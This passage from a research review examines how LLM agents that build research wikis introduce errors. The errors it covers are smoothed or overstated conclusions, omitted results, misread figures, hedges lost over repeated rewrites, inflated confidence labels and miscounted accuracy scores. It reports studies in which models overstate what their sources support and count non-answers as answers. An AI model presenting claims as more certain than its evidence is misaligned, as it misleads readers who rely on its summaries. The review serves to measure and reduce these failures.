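The newest models Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from early 2025. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested more recent systems on a harder task, writing long reports from many sources. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the cited evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole is weaker or narrower than the conclusion.

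To measure this, a program picks out each report's main conclusions. One agent searches all the cited documents for support, and a second searches them for limits, conditions and contrary results. The program groups both agents' findings by topic, and a model scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a conclusion that scores 3 or more as materially misleading.

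On the largest of four question sets, the share of conclusions that reached that level was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, just over half for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are approximate, since a human annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the scoring model had placed at that level. The order of the systems is still informative. Claude models stayed closest to their sources in the 2025 study but did clearly worse than the GPT models in this one, so an operator can't rely on a developer's past record.

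Reports repeatedly joined separate findings into a conclusion that nobody had tested. One stated that three speed-up techniques would together keep very large models fast, although the sources had shown only that each could help in particular settings. Smoothing was also more pronounced when the system was asked which of two approaches was better, because it dropped qualifications to justify a choice. Users of a research wiki ask many such questions, and write-back stores the answers.

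Part of the problem was that the systems opened few of the pages they cited (19% for Luna and 2% for Sonnet 5) and otherwise relied on what the search tool returned. An agent that ingests a paper has the full text, which should help. Singha Roy and colleagues gave the two systems the full documents, instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, or both, and found that the full text alone was not enough.

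| Share of conclusions scoring 3 or more | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions helped here, whereas the warning against inaccuracies backfired in the 2025 study. Both the models and the instructions differed. A request to match scope and strength specifies the likely error, while "Don't introduce inaccuracies" gives a model nothing specific to look for. A wiki's schema could include a request to match scope and strength without extra work.

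A separate check should help further, as it did with the false near matches in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*. In a larger test from the same paper, models rejected 120 of their 138 wrong descriptions and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. The models had written these overstatements even though they could recognize most of them when checking.

Better models may not close this gap. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but their ordinary answers differed more from those judgments. For a knowledge base, this suggests having the agent write the page first and then compare each sentence with the paper in a fresh session.

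### What a low hallucination rate leaves out

The audit of the Large Knowledge Model (LKM) is much more reassuring. Huang and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in 0.97% of the 3,904 objects extracted from 100 papers, or about 38 errors. That rate is low for automatic extraction, but each paper yields about 39 objects, so roughly a third of papers would contain at least one error if errors fell at random. The confirmed errors included correct numbers attached to the wrong thing and results with their direction reversed. For method M, a reversal would mean recording that it made the model more deceptive.

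The true error rate could be higher. A language model compared every object with the full paper, and experts reviewed only the objects it flagged, so any incorrect object the model missed was counted as correct.

The larger gap is omission, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure. The percentage is the number of errors divided by the number of objects in the database, so it excludes any result that the extraction skipped. If LKM stored M's first run and left out the second, the audit would count no error. The audit also does not show how many weak points and experimental conditions LKM missed.

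Other evidence suggests that capable models omit more than they invent. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on cancer research papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers with no hallucinations or distortions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more than any other model in the study, including the smaller ones. The models also tended to leave out the same information, so comparing two models' summaries would miss many omissions.

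How much an omission matters depends on what is missing. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), a researcher asked for the main limitations of a method and received an answer that looked plausible but left out the method's exponential scaling, which caused all its other computational problems.

Medicine has the same difficulty. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations now find omission to be the most common failure when models draft summaries of patient records. Their program learns from older summaries which sentences in a record clinicians usually include, then lists important ones that the new summary doesn't cover, for 3 to 13 cents per summary. A similar tool could learn from reviews that scientists wrote by hand. It would probably be good at flagging a missing sample size but less good at flagging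 the omission of an unusual contrary result, because it would learn what people typically mention.

### Results that appear only in figures

Huang and colleagues add that LKM may capture evidence incompletely when that evidence is mainly in figures, tables or equations. Figures are a particular risk because models still make elementary mistakes with images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when each had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times.

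An agent normally reads each chart once, so the single-try rate better describes any one reading. The stricter figure is closer to what a reader needs from a whole knowledge base, where many readings must all be correct.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was only off by one or had a single wrong element. If an agent reads a bar in a chart as 13% instead of 14%, nobody will notice from the summary alone.

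More reasoning doesn't help much with images. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistent accuracy fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3 on visual ones. Reading a figure several times would expose only some of the mistakes, because about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. Different models also often failed on the same variant, so a second model might produce the same wrong reading.

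These rates don't transfer directly to figures in journals. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, gave the models no tools, and included just 28 questions about charts and graphs. An agent could also avoid much of the risk by taking numbers from the paper's text or data files when they appear there.

### Rewriting the same page many times

An agent usually revises its summaries as it adds new sources. Karpathy describes updates to 10 to 15 pages for each new source, so 100 sources would lead to 1,000 to 1,500 page updates. Across 300 pages, that averages three to five updates per page, and a central page such as the one on deception would have many more. If the agent works from the existing page each time, a qualifier remains only if the agent keeps it in every rewrite.

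If each rewrite keeps a given qualifier with probability 0.95, the qualifier survives *n* rewrites with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten rewrites and 36% for twenty. M's claim has two qualifiers, "in one model" and "on one test". The chance that both survive ten rewrites is about 36%, if losing one doesn't change the chance of losing the other.

This calculation assumes that every rewrite carries the same independent risk, that a lost qualifier never returns, and that the agent copies from the previous version. If the agent went back to the paper every time, the chance would stay at 95% however often the page changed.

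Experiments that pass a text along a chain of models show that the risk of losing a detail is far from constant. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrite a 195-word news story about library renovations 100 times, each time working only from the previous version, and ran this chain 100 times. On average, about nine of the 26 details they tracked survived to the end. Two-thirds of the details were gone after 20 rewrites, and little changed after that. If every detail had faced the same risk at each step, only about 19% would have been lost by then.

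The outline of the story survived. The name of the city lasted through every chain, but half of the hedged phrases disappeared in about one rewrite, and percentages and quotations had half-lives of one to three rewrites. In this setting, 0.95 would be far too optimistic for a hedge. However, the prompt asked each model to pass on "the important parts", which invites cuts, and an agent told to preserve details should do better. In support of this, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran an earlier chain experiment without the instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible", and the text drifted from the original significantly faster.

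### Random loss and drift

Rewriting can change a claim through random loss or drift. In random loss, details disappear or change with no overall direction, so some pages end up too strong and others too weak. In drift, most changes push the claim in the same direction, so repeated rewriting takes it further from its source. Random loss of qualifiers easily produces drift, because dropping either "in one model" or "on one test" makes the claim broader, even if the choice between them is random.

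A summary can make a finding sound more certain or less certain than the paper did, and researchers can count the changes in each direction. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used another model to judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain. Even when the task was only to paraphrase a scientific finding, between 38% and 64% of the outputs changed its certainty. Across the scientific tasks, three models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The other two, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3, raised and lowered it about equally often, which looks more like random error.

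The direction was clearer for whole abstracts, where all five models raised certainty at least three times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues have not yet validated that measurement against human judgments.

Each model also paraphrased its own output five times. The scientific findings changed most in the first rewrite and little after that. The radiology reports kept changing, and the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five. Radiology reports contain about three times as many words expressing uncertainty as the scientific sentences, which may give models more to remove. An alignment paper with many caveats might change more like the radiology reports, but nobody has tested that.

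When an explicit instruction to preserve certainty was added to two more general ones, increases and decreases in certainty came close to balancing. But about 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty, so the instructions mostly replaced drift in one direction with random error. The knowledge base as a whole becomes less biased, but a reader who consults one page still can't tell whether it overstates or understates its source.

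Ghafouri and Ferrara found another kind of drift. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and put each through 100 successive rewrites. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The tentative ones became more certain and the overconfident ones less so. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) had already described similar pulls toward a fixed level in other properties, such as a text's length and positivity.

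This could harm a knowledge base even if its average certainty stayed about right, because after enough rewrites a preliminary result and a well-established one would sound alike. Readers may not notice the loss. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's follow-up experiments, people rated the rewritten texts as more credible and polished than the originals but recalled fewer facts from them.

Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, is a common suggestion, but the evidence conflicts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that controlling the temperature and restricting the prompt limited distortion in chains of translations. But Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at a temperature of 0 in every model. The studies measured different properties on different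 models, so an operator would need to test the effect on their own summaries.

The type of damage also depends on the model. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) examined documents that models had edited repeatedly. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Most of the rest was wrongly altered content. The weaker models did more damage overall, but a reader may notice a missing paragraph more easily than a changed number.

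### AI translations on Wikipedia

Errors can enter even in translation, which ought to be safer than summarizing because the translator has no reason to leave anything out or add anything. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models and says it has published more than 1,500. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that volunteer editors found OKA translations with swapped sources and new, unsourced sentences. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs based on unrelated material.

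Another draft, about the La Bourdonnaye family, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origin. The editor Ilyas Lebleu looked it up and found that the page didn't mention the family. Lebleu also checked the first few translations on a list and found errors there, which suggests that the known cases were not just the worst ones. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, and it doesn't separate the models' errors from those of the people who copied and pasted the text.

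OKA already had human review, but the errors still reached Wikipedia. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, says that translators must check their text against the cited sources and that senior editors look at samples. OKA advertised the job at $397 a month for 5 to 20 articles a week. Zimmermann says that OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota, though some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the time spent.

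Wikipedia's editors let the OKA project continue but decided to block any of its translators who receive four warnings within six months for text that fails verification and then make another such error. They may also delete a blocked translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it, but deletion doesn't change summaries elsewhere that already rely on the text.

OKA has since added a check in which a second model compares each translation with the original article and lists discrepancies, omissions and inaccuracies. Zimmermann says that early results are promising and that the check supplements human review. It should catch a paragraph that the first model added, but not a false citation that was already in the original article, because the two versions would agree. Someone has to check the cited book to find an error like that, as Lebleu did.

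## How confidence labels are assigned and why they rise

Few readers will look up the cited page of a book, as Ilyas Lebleu did on Wikipedia. Most will judge a claim by what they see in the entry, which may include a confidence label. Suppose the agent puts "85%" beside the sentence "M reduces deceptive answers". One reader may think this means that M probably works, another that the sentence matches the paper, and a third that the page as a whole is good. The right label can be very different for each meaning.

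| What the label measures | Question | Answer for the page on M |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | How likely is it that M reduces deception? | Uncertain, because one paper tried it on one model and one test |
| Fidelity of the summary | Does the page match the paper? | Yes, if the agent kept both numbers and both conditions |
| Quality of the page | Is the page clear, complete and well cited? | Possibly, whether or not M works |

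A confidence score alone doesn't show what kind of doubt it measures. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MAGG, in which agents turn documents into a knowledge graph, a database of short statements that each link two things by a named relation. In one example, an agent proposes that "Minimum Bayes-Risk" is used for statistical machine translation, with a confidence of 0.62. The only problem is the name, which the source gives as "Minimum Bayes-Risk decoding". Someone who saw the 0.62 in a finished database could mistake it for doubt about whether the technique works.

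Duran, Tobler and Vallières (*Every Edge Needs a Quote*, 2026) built a database of which hospitals use which healthcare software. It stores a verbatim quote with every entry, and its scores measure whether the web page supports the entry. They point out that a quote shows what a page stated when the program retrieved it, not whether the statement is still true. Similarly, a perfect fidelity score for the page on M would mean only that the paper reports the result.

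The Longterm Wiki's main score rates a whole page's quality from 0 to 100, combining ratings for novelty, rigor, actionability and completeness. A separate number rates the page's importance. Of the four ratings, only rigor has much to do with whether the claims are true, so a page's score could rise as it became more complete, even if its central claim was wrong.

### Who or what sets the label

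The easiest method is to have the model that writes a page add a confidence number while writing it. This is how the Longterm Wiki got the uncited percentages and grades that Gooen warned might be guesses. Such guesses may be accurate, but readers can't check that from the page.

The Longterm Wiki's documentation is stricter about page quality: only a grading script may set the score, "never manually or by LLM self-assessment". But the automatic test for this rule only checks that a page with a quality score also has ratings, so an agent could make up both and pass. The rule also doesn't cover percentages in a page's text, such as the estimated probability of a risk.

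A second model can set the label instead. It isn't judging its own draft, but it can still be inconsistent. On one software vendor's website, Duran and colleagues found the same one-sentence testimonial on several partner pages, each under a different company's name. When they asked a language model whether each page showed that the named company used the vendor's product, it answered yes for three pages and no for a fourth.

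To deal with this, the system queries the same model five times and counts the votes. This exposes some of the variation in the model's answers, which can be large. In another part of the system, three identical requests to extract relations from one page returned 1, 39 and 2 relations. But repeated votes can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, so five yes votes from one model are much weaker evidence than five people independently agreeing.

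MAGG's votes have the same limitation. Three agents with different roles vote on an uncertain statement, on a scale from −1 (strong reject) to +1 (strong accept). The system multiplies each vote by the agent's stated confidence and by a fixed weight for its role, then adds up the weighted votes. In the experiments, every agent ran on GPT-5. Bykampadi and colleagues cite earlier research as showing that disagreement between agents is a better guide to reliability than one model's stated confidence, but MAGG's total depends partly on stated confidence.

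The second model's judgment also depends on what it sees. Duran and colleagues tested a checker on 176 true relations. It accepted 162 when it read the whole page without the quote that the first model had chosen, but only 141 when it also saw the quote. They suggest that a weak quote biases the checker. In a research wiki, a reviewing agent should therefore read the paper before it sees the first agent's evidence or label.

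Other systems compute the label with a fixed formula. One extension of the LLM wiki pattern scores each claim by how many sources support it, how recently someone confirmed it and whether anything contradicts it. Anyone can redo the calculation, but the designer still chooses the weights, and nothing guarantees that claims scored 0.85 are right 85% of the time.

Checking a sample of past claims and setting confidence labels by how many were right is the only method that ties the labels directly to results. It takes more work because someone has to produce the correct answers, but without it nobody can tell whether labels from any other method are calibrated.

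### What calibration measures

Calibration compares stated confidence with the share of claims that are true. Suppose someone checks 200 claims. The agent gave 100 of them the label 90%, and 75 of those are true. It gave the other 100 the label 60%, and 65 of those are true. The 90% label is 15 points too high and the 60% label is 5 points too low. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims with each label, which here is 10 points.

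The overall figures hide most of the problem. The labels average 75% confidence, and 70% of the claims are true, which makes the knowledge base seem only five points overconfident.

To be useful, labels must also separate true claims from false ones. If the agent labeled every one of these claims 70%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use the labels to decide which claims to trust. The standard measure of separation is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The two labels in the example have an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

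Testing calibration takes many checks. If someone checks 20 claims labeled 90% and finds 18 correct, the result matches the label but is also compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. Narrowing that range to three percentage points either way would take nearly 400 checks for that one label. A small wiki may not have that many claims at any single level, so its operator would do better with three or four broad grades than with exact percentages.

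The greater obstacle is knowing which claims are true. A person can test a fidelity label by checking the claim against the paper, but testing a label on the strength of the evidence for M requires trying M on other models, and the result might take years or never come. Operators can therefore calibrate fidelity labels fairly soon after building a base, while labels for scientific strength may remain informed judgments for a long time.

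### A score built from checked answers

The hospital software database shows how well a fidelity score can work. Duran and colleagues collected 6,428 proposed relations from web pages about 61 products. Each relation had a verdict on whether the page supported it, five votes on each of several yes-or-no questions, a record of how the program had handled the entry, and details such as the length of the quote.

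They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that weighs such inputs and produces a number between 0 and 1. On relations it had not seen, it reached an AUC of 0.887. The share of votes agreeing that the page supported the claim contributed most to the prediction, so repeated votes from one model are informative even though they are not independent.

From the results at different thresholds, one can work out roughly how accurate the relations were at each level of the ranking.

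| Relations, from highest to lowest score | Supported by the page |
|---|---|
| First 3,623 | 95% |
| Next 736 | About 83% |
| Next 433 | About 60% |
| Remaining 1,636 | About 31% |

This ranking is good because accuracy falls steadily with the score. An operator who accepted the first three groups could correctly report that 90% of accepted relations were supported. But labeling each relation "90%" would overstate the accuracy of the last 433 by 30 points, so each entry should keep its own score after it passes the threshold.

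The ranking is much weaker at the very top. Only the 12 highest-scoring relations reached 99% accuracy, because relations below them could have identical inputs and still differ in whether they were correct. No threshold would therefore justify a "99%" label on a large part of this database.

The score might also fail on another subject. Most versions of the formula gave the most weight to whether a relation concerned a customer. They favored customer relations because 85% of those proposed on these pages were correct, compared with 63% of proposed links between products. Duran and colleagues recommend removing this input before using the score elsewhere. In a research wiki, a similar formula might give high scores to a conference's bad papers because claims from that conference are usually right.

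The answer key has its own errors. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the verdicts, 14% of them changed after Claude Opus 5 rechecked them, and a person read only some. Duran and colleagues also leave calibration for future work, so it is still unknown whether a score of 0.8 from this formula means an 80% chance of being correct. The result is encouraging for fidelity labels, but it doesn't show that models can judge scientific evidence, because deciding whether a page presents a hospital as a customer is easier than deciding whether an experiment supports a general claim about language models.

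### A formula that rewards agreement with old entries

Label inflation, a rise without new independent evidence, can happen gradually as a base fills up, or within minutes as a result passes from one step of a program to the next. MAGG's formula makes the gradual kind possible. After an agent proposes a statement, another one looks for supporting sentences in the source, and the system then computes:

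final score = base confidence × type of evidence × strength of evidence + adjustment

The base confidence comes from the agent that extracted the statement. The type of evidence counts as 1.0 if the source states the claim explicitly, 0.85 if the source implies it and 0.7 if the agent had to infer it. The model also assigns the supporting passage a strength from 0 to 1.

The adjustment comes from an optional step in which a model compares the new statement with up to 30 earlier ones. If it judges that they support the new statement, the score rises by 0.15. If the new statement refines an old one, the score rises by 0.1, and if they contradict each other, it falls by 0.3.

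Suppose an agent proposes a claim with a base confidence of 0.8, the source implies the claim (a factor of 0.85), and the passage has a strength of 0.9. Before any adjustment, the score is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.612. MAGG rejects claims that score below 0.35, accepts those that score 0.7 or higher at this stage, and puts the rest to a vote. The same claim, backed by the same passage, can therefore be accepted, rejected or put to a vote.

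| Comparison with earlier entries | Score | Result at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable | 0.612 | Vote |
| An earlier entry supports it | 0.762 | Accepted without a vote |
| It refines an earlier entry | 0.712 | Accepted without a vote |
| An earlier entry contradicts it | 0.312 | Rejected without a vote |

The rise to 0.762 would be reasonable if the earlier entry came from a separate experiment. But Bykampadi and colleagues' instructions for this step don't require checking whether the two entries have different sources. If the earlier entry came from the same paper, or from a review that repeats it, the system counts one piece of evidence twice and skips the vote as a result. A simple safeguard would be to give the bonus only when the agent can name a separate experiment behind the earlier entry.

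The penalty may do more harm than the bonus. Suppose the base contains the false statement that M cut deceptive answers to 4%, and an agent then reads the correct figure in another source. The correct claim contradicts the existing entry, so its score falls from 0.612 to 0.312 and the system discards it without a vote. The false entry stays only because it was added first. It would be safer to send every contradiction to review, whatever the score, so that someone looks at both sources.

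These outcomes follow from the formula, but nobody has measured how often they occur. As further checks in MAGG, another agent compares accepted statements with the source text, and "domain expert" agents, which are also language models, decide what enters the graph. A blind review compared statements admitted only by MAGG with statements admitted only by a version that lacked these checks. People judged 34 of 40 statements from MAGG to be at least partly supported by their source, compared with 25 of 40 from the other version. All 20 statements that the expert agents had revised were at least partly supported.

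The same review gives reason to doubt that agreement should raise a score by a fixed amount. Bykampadi and colleagues suggest that statements admitted by both systems form a "high-confidence core". Reviewers checked 20 of these statements and found 17 (85%) at least partly supported, the same rate as for statements that only MAGG admitted. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that agreement between two systems running on the same model added anything to MAGG's own checks.

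### Doubts that disappear in storage

A claim can also end up worded more confidently when a program saves it, even if the knowledge base has no numerical labels. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn an agent's conversations into short stored facts. In each of ten constructed cases, both products rewrote a tentative remark as a flat statement. A third system, which stored each remark word for word, never did. Both products used the same model to extract the facts, so this is closer to one result about summarizing conversations than to two separate findings.

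The problem can occur even when no one plants false information. Kwon also built sessions in which a remark about someone's role had once been true but was now out of date. Both products updated the stored fact when the conversation included the correction, but when the change happened outside the conversation, both kept the old remark as a confident fact in all four sessions and did not mark it as possibly stale.

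In a research wiki, it therefore matters whether a claim is graded before or after it is rewritten. Suppose a paper states that M "may reduce" deception, and the agent stores this as "M reduces deception". If a second model grades the stored sentence without opening the paper, it never sees the hedge and might give the claim a higher label than it would have given the original. Belem and colleagues found that models often make a sentence more certain when they rewrite it, so a grader that works from summaries will run into this problem regularly.

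Kwon recommends keeping the tentative wording in the store. Adding a warning afterward is less reliable, partly because models do not always follow such warnings. But if the original remark was confident and wrong, keeping its wording doesn't help, and only a second source can reveal the error.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loss between agents. An agent may be unsure which of several answers is right but pass on only the one it chose, for example as a database query or a filled-in field. The next agent receives a valid entry with no sign of the uncertainty. The paper compares ways of passing the uncertainty along, measured by AUC. A single number scored 0.67 and 0.77 in two sets of results, and a written description scored 0.79 in both. The model's internal state scored highest, at 0.87 and 0.89, but a wiki page can't hold that in a form people can read.

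Words had a large advantage over a number in one set of results and a small one in the other. They are also more useful in a knowledge base, because a later reader can learn what to look for from "one model, one test" but not from "0.6". Agents may shorten the description in later rewrites, so it is safer to keep it in a separate field that they copy without rephrasing.

### Non-answers counted as answers

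Saboia Moreira and Sweet's case study describes a program that reads a company's website and answers a standard set of 20 questions about it. Two of its results were 20 out of 20, but an audit cut them to 14 and 12. The scores were inflated because the program counted any response from the model as an answered question, even a reply that something was "not visible on this page".

A researcher found the error by accident while testing a colleague's new version on three companies with known answers. The model had given "Prior knowledge" as the source of one answer. It was filling gaps from its training data when it couldn't find evidence on the page, which raised the question of whether older results had similar problems.

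The project had saved every response from the earlier experiments, so the researcher could audit them by searching for hedging phrases, without running anything again.

When the researcher fixed the rule and ran both experiments again, each scored 18 out of 20. The program used its own count to decide when to stop reading, so the inflated count had made it stop too early. With the correct count, it read more pages and found more answers, and the number of distinct concepts it extracted from one site rose from 16 to 54. The audit's scores of 14 and 12 are still correct for the original runs.

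In this case the total was wrong from the day it entered the wiki, and the label did not rise gradually over months. The individual responses were suitably cautious, but the program dropped their caveats when it added them up. A check for hedging phrases could miss some errors, because an answer the model gave from memory in a confident tone, without naming its source, would still count as evidence.

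The wiki keeps the original scores beside the audited ones, so an agent that retrieves only the old line would still find "20/20". The old entry therefore needs a note pointing to the correction.

### The Longterm Wiki's 98%

A program compares the Longterm Wiki's records with outside sources and publishes the results. In May 2026, the wiki's *All Source Checks* page showed an accuracy rate of 98% and listed 74% of checked records as verified correct. The next table compares the May figures with those on an earlier copy of the page, which lists checks up to March 31.

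| | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Records checked | 12,306 | 10,239 |
| Verified correct | 8,618 (70%) | 7,562 (74%) |
| Partly correct | 2,047 | 1,194 |
| Contradicted by the source | 385 | 141 |
| Outdated | 26 | 28 |
| Impossible to verify | 1,230 | 1,314 |
| Displayed accuracy rate | 95% | 98% |

The page doesn't give the number of partly correct records, but that number equals the total with issues minus the contradicted and outdated records.

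The page also gives its formula, which divides the confirmed records by the sum of confirmed, wrong and outdated ones. For May, that is 7,562 ÷ 7,731, or 97.8%. The formula leaves out the 1,194 partly correct records and the 1,314 that the program could not verify, which together make up almost a quarter of the total.

The unverifiable records can arguably be left out, since being unable to check a record doesn't show that it is wrong. Leaving out the partly correct ones is harder to justify, because the program checked them and found something wrong. Counting them as not fully correct lowers the rate to 85%. If the unverifiable records are included too, between 74% and 87% of all the records are fully correct, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones are right and assuming that the program's other judgments are sound.

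The formula also allows the displayed accuracy to rise when the evidence gets worse. If a source contradicts a record and the link then stops working, the record can move from "contradicted" to "unverifiable" and drop out of the calculation. The number of unverifiable records with dead links rose from 38 in March to 265 in May. If all 141 contradicted records became unverifiable in this way, the displayed accuracy would rise to 99.6%, although every error would remain on the wiki.

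It isn't clear how much of the rise from 95% to 98% reflects better records. The share verified as correct also rose, from 70% to 74%, which suggests some improvement. But the base had about 2,000 fewer records in May than in March, and about 1,000 fewer verified ones, so the operators may have deleted doubtful entries as well as correcting them. The counting method may also have changed, since the page listed one result per record in March but 14,217 results for 10,239 records in May. These figures show that the summary was misleading on both dates, but not that individual labels rose without evidence.

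The 98% also covers only part of the wiki. Typical records in the Longterm Wiki's list are an organization's revenue, a person's birth year or the location of a headquarters. These are the easiest facts to check, so the result is little evidence of the accuracy of the arguments and probability estimates on the pages about AI risk. A reader could easily apply the 98% to those estimates, where Gooen's warning about guesses matters most.

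### Labels that are too low

Labels can also be too low, and some of the Longterm Wiki's verdicts from March were too harsh. Its program marked the correct web address of the chipmaker TSMC as contradicted by the source, and the correct address of another chipmaker, AMD, as unverifiable. Such errors lower the displayed figures, so the true accuracy of the simplest records could be higher than 74%. Someone would have to check a random sample by hand to find out whether the harsh verdicts outnumber the lenient ones.

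Duran and colleagues measured more systematically how many correct relations a cautious rule rejects. Before they built the fitted score, their system used a fixed rule that rejected a relation if it failed any of several questions. Of the relations the system accepted, 94% were correct. But exactly half of the 2,796 relations it rejected were correct too, so a rejection alone gave almost no indication of whether a relation was true, although correct relations were more common among the proposals as a whole.

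Much of this loss occurred because the voting model was given at most 6,000 characters around the quote, a limit meant to keep its task manageable. The decisive evidence was often further away, for example in a heading that introduced a set of customer logos. An earlier step that processed the whole page had confirmed 594 of the relations that the votes then rejected, and 391 of those were correct. An agent that grades a scientific claim from one paragraph has the same problem when the sample size is in the methods section and the main caveat is in an appendix.

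Duran and colleagues accepted this trade-off because a wrongly listed customer could mislead a hospital about to buy software, while a missing one did less harm. In a research base, either error can be the worse one. If the page on M wrongly rates the method as proven, somebody may rely on it in a real system. If the base wrongly rejects a report that M failed on a second model, M also looks better than it is, and the page has no low label to warn readers. An operator who tightens the rules for accepting claims should therefore apply them less strictly to contrary results, or at least keep the rejected ones where readers can find them.

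## How merging and linking carry one error to many entries

A report that M failed on a second model can warn readers of M's page only if the agent files the report under M and links it as a contradiction. If the agent gets either step wrong, readers can be misled by entries whose own text is correct.

| Step | Wrong decision | Effect on other entries |
|---|---|---|
| Matching names | A new paper uses the letter M for something else, and the agent takes it for method M | The paper's results go onto M's page |
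| Merging records | The agent combines M with a later variant | Each method takes on the other's successes and failures |
| Typing a link | The agent marks a failed replication as "supports" | Evidence against M raises confidence in it |
| Inferring a claim | The agent assumes that another method, N, is a version of M | Any result for M can reappear as a result for N |

### Matching names and merging records

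*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes how GPTKB 2.0, a knowledge base of facts about the world extracted from a language model, handles things with several names and names shared by several things. When a name comes up, a model is given the statement it came from and the five most similar existing entries, each with a short description. The model then picks a match, labels the name as new or reports that it is unsure. For example, if the statement lists "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, the model can identify it as the film rather than the city.

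The program reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. Hu and colleagues checked samples of 100 decisions by hand. The program was right in 98% of the sampled merges between mentions with the same name and 91% of those between mentions with different names. All 100 pairs it kept apart despite a shared name were different things.

A wrong merge can also cause more wrong merges. The program adds the new name to the entity's list of aliases, which makes it more likely to link later mentions of that name to the same wrong entity. If the same relation and name have led to the same entity more than 50 times, the program reuses that answer without querying the model, even if the model was wrong every time.

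Accuracy was lower in *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026), a tool that builds smaller bases on topics such as ancient Babylon, mostly with open models. Of 61 sampled merges into an existing entity, 78% were correct, give or take about 11 points. Most errors joined related but distinct things, such as the general term "sun god" and the sun god Shamash. A research base has many pairs like this, because a method and its variants have similar names and descriptions.

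A stricter setting raised the accuracy of merges from 73% to 87%, but it left 1,104 entities on Babylon instead of 662, many of them duplicates. Duplicates also do harm, because readers of M's page won't see a failure of M that is filed under another name. The Large Knowledge Model (LKM) is stricter still and merges two claims only if their type, wording and parameters are identical. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves paraphrases of one claim as separate entries.

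Leaving possible duplicates separate is usually better, because an operator can merge them later in one step. Splitting a merged page means working out which method each sentence was about, and the agent may have rewritten those sentences several times since the merge.

### Labeling a link as support or contradiction

After linking two entries, the agent may label the link. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) used a language model to label citations as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work, based on the citing sentence and the surrounding text. The model's labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators at a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to study trends across thousands of papers, but it leaves many individual labels in doubt.

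An agent can also misread a label that was applied correctly. In that scheme, "contrasting" includes citations of a baseline that the new paper improves on. If a later paper confirms that M works and then presents something better, the correct label is "contrasting", but an agent that reads it as "contradicts" would count a successful replication as evidence against M. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It labels citations as critique, adoption, benchmark or neutral, allows a citation to have more than one of the first three, and uses a separate label for whether the attitude is positive or negative.

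Test scores for this kind of labeling may overstate how well it works on real papers. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) describes a system that compares a claim with passages from a paper and labels the claim "supports", "contradicts" or "not enough information". Its benchmark has 656 examples, and the 225 contradictions come from sentences that GPT-3.5 had negated. The conflict between "M reduces deception" and "M does not reduce deception" is fairly easy to see. Real papers usually disagree less directly, for instance because their experiments tested M on different models.

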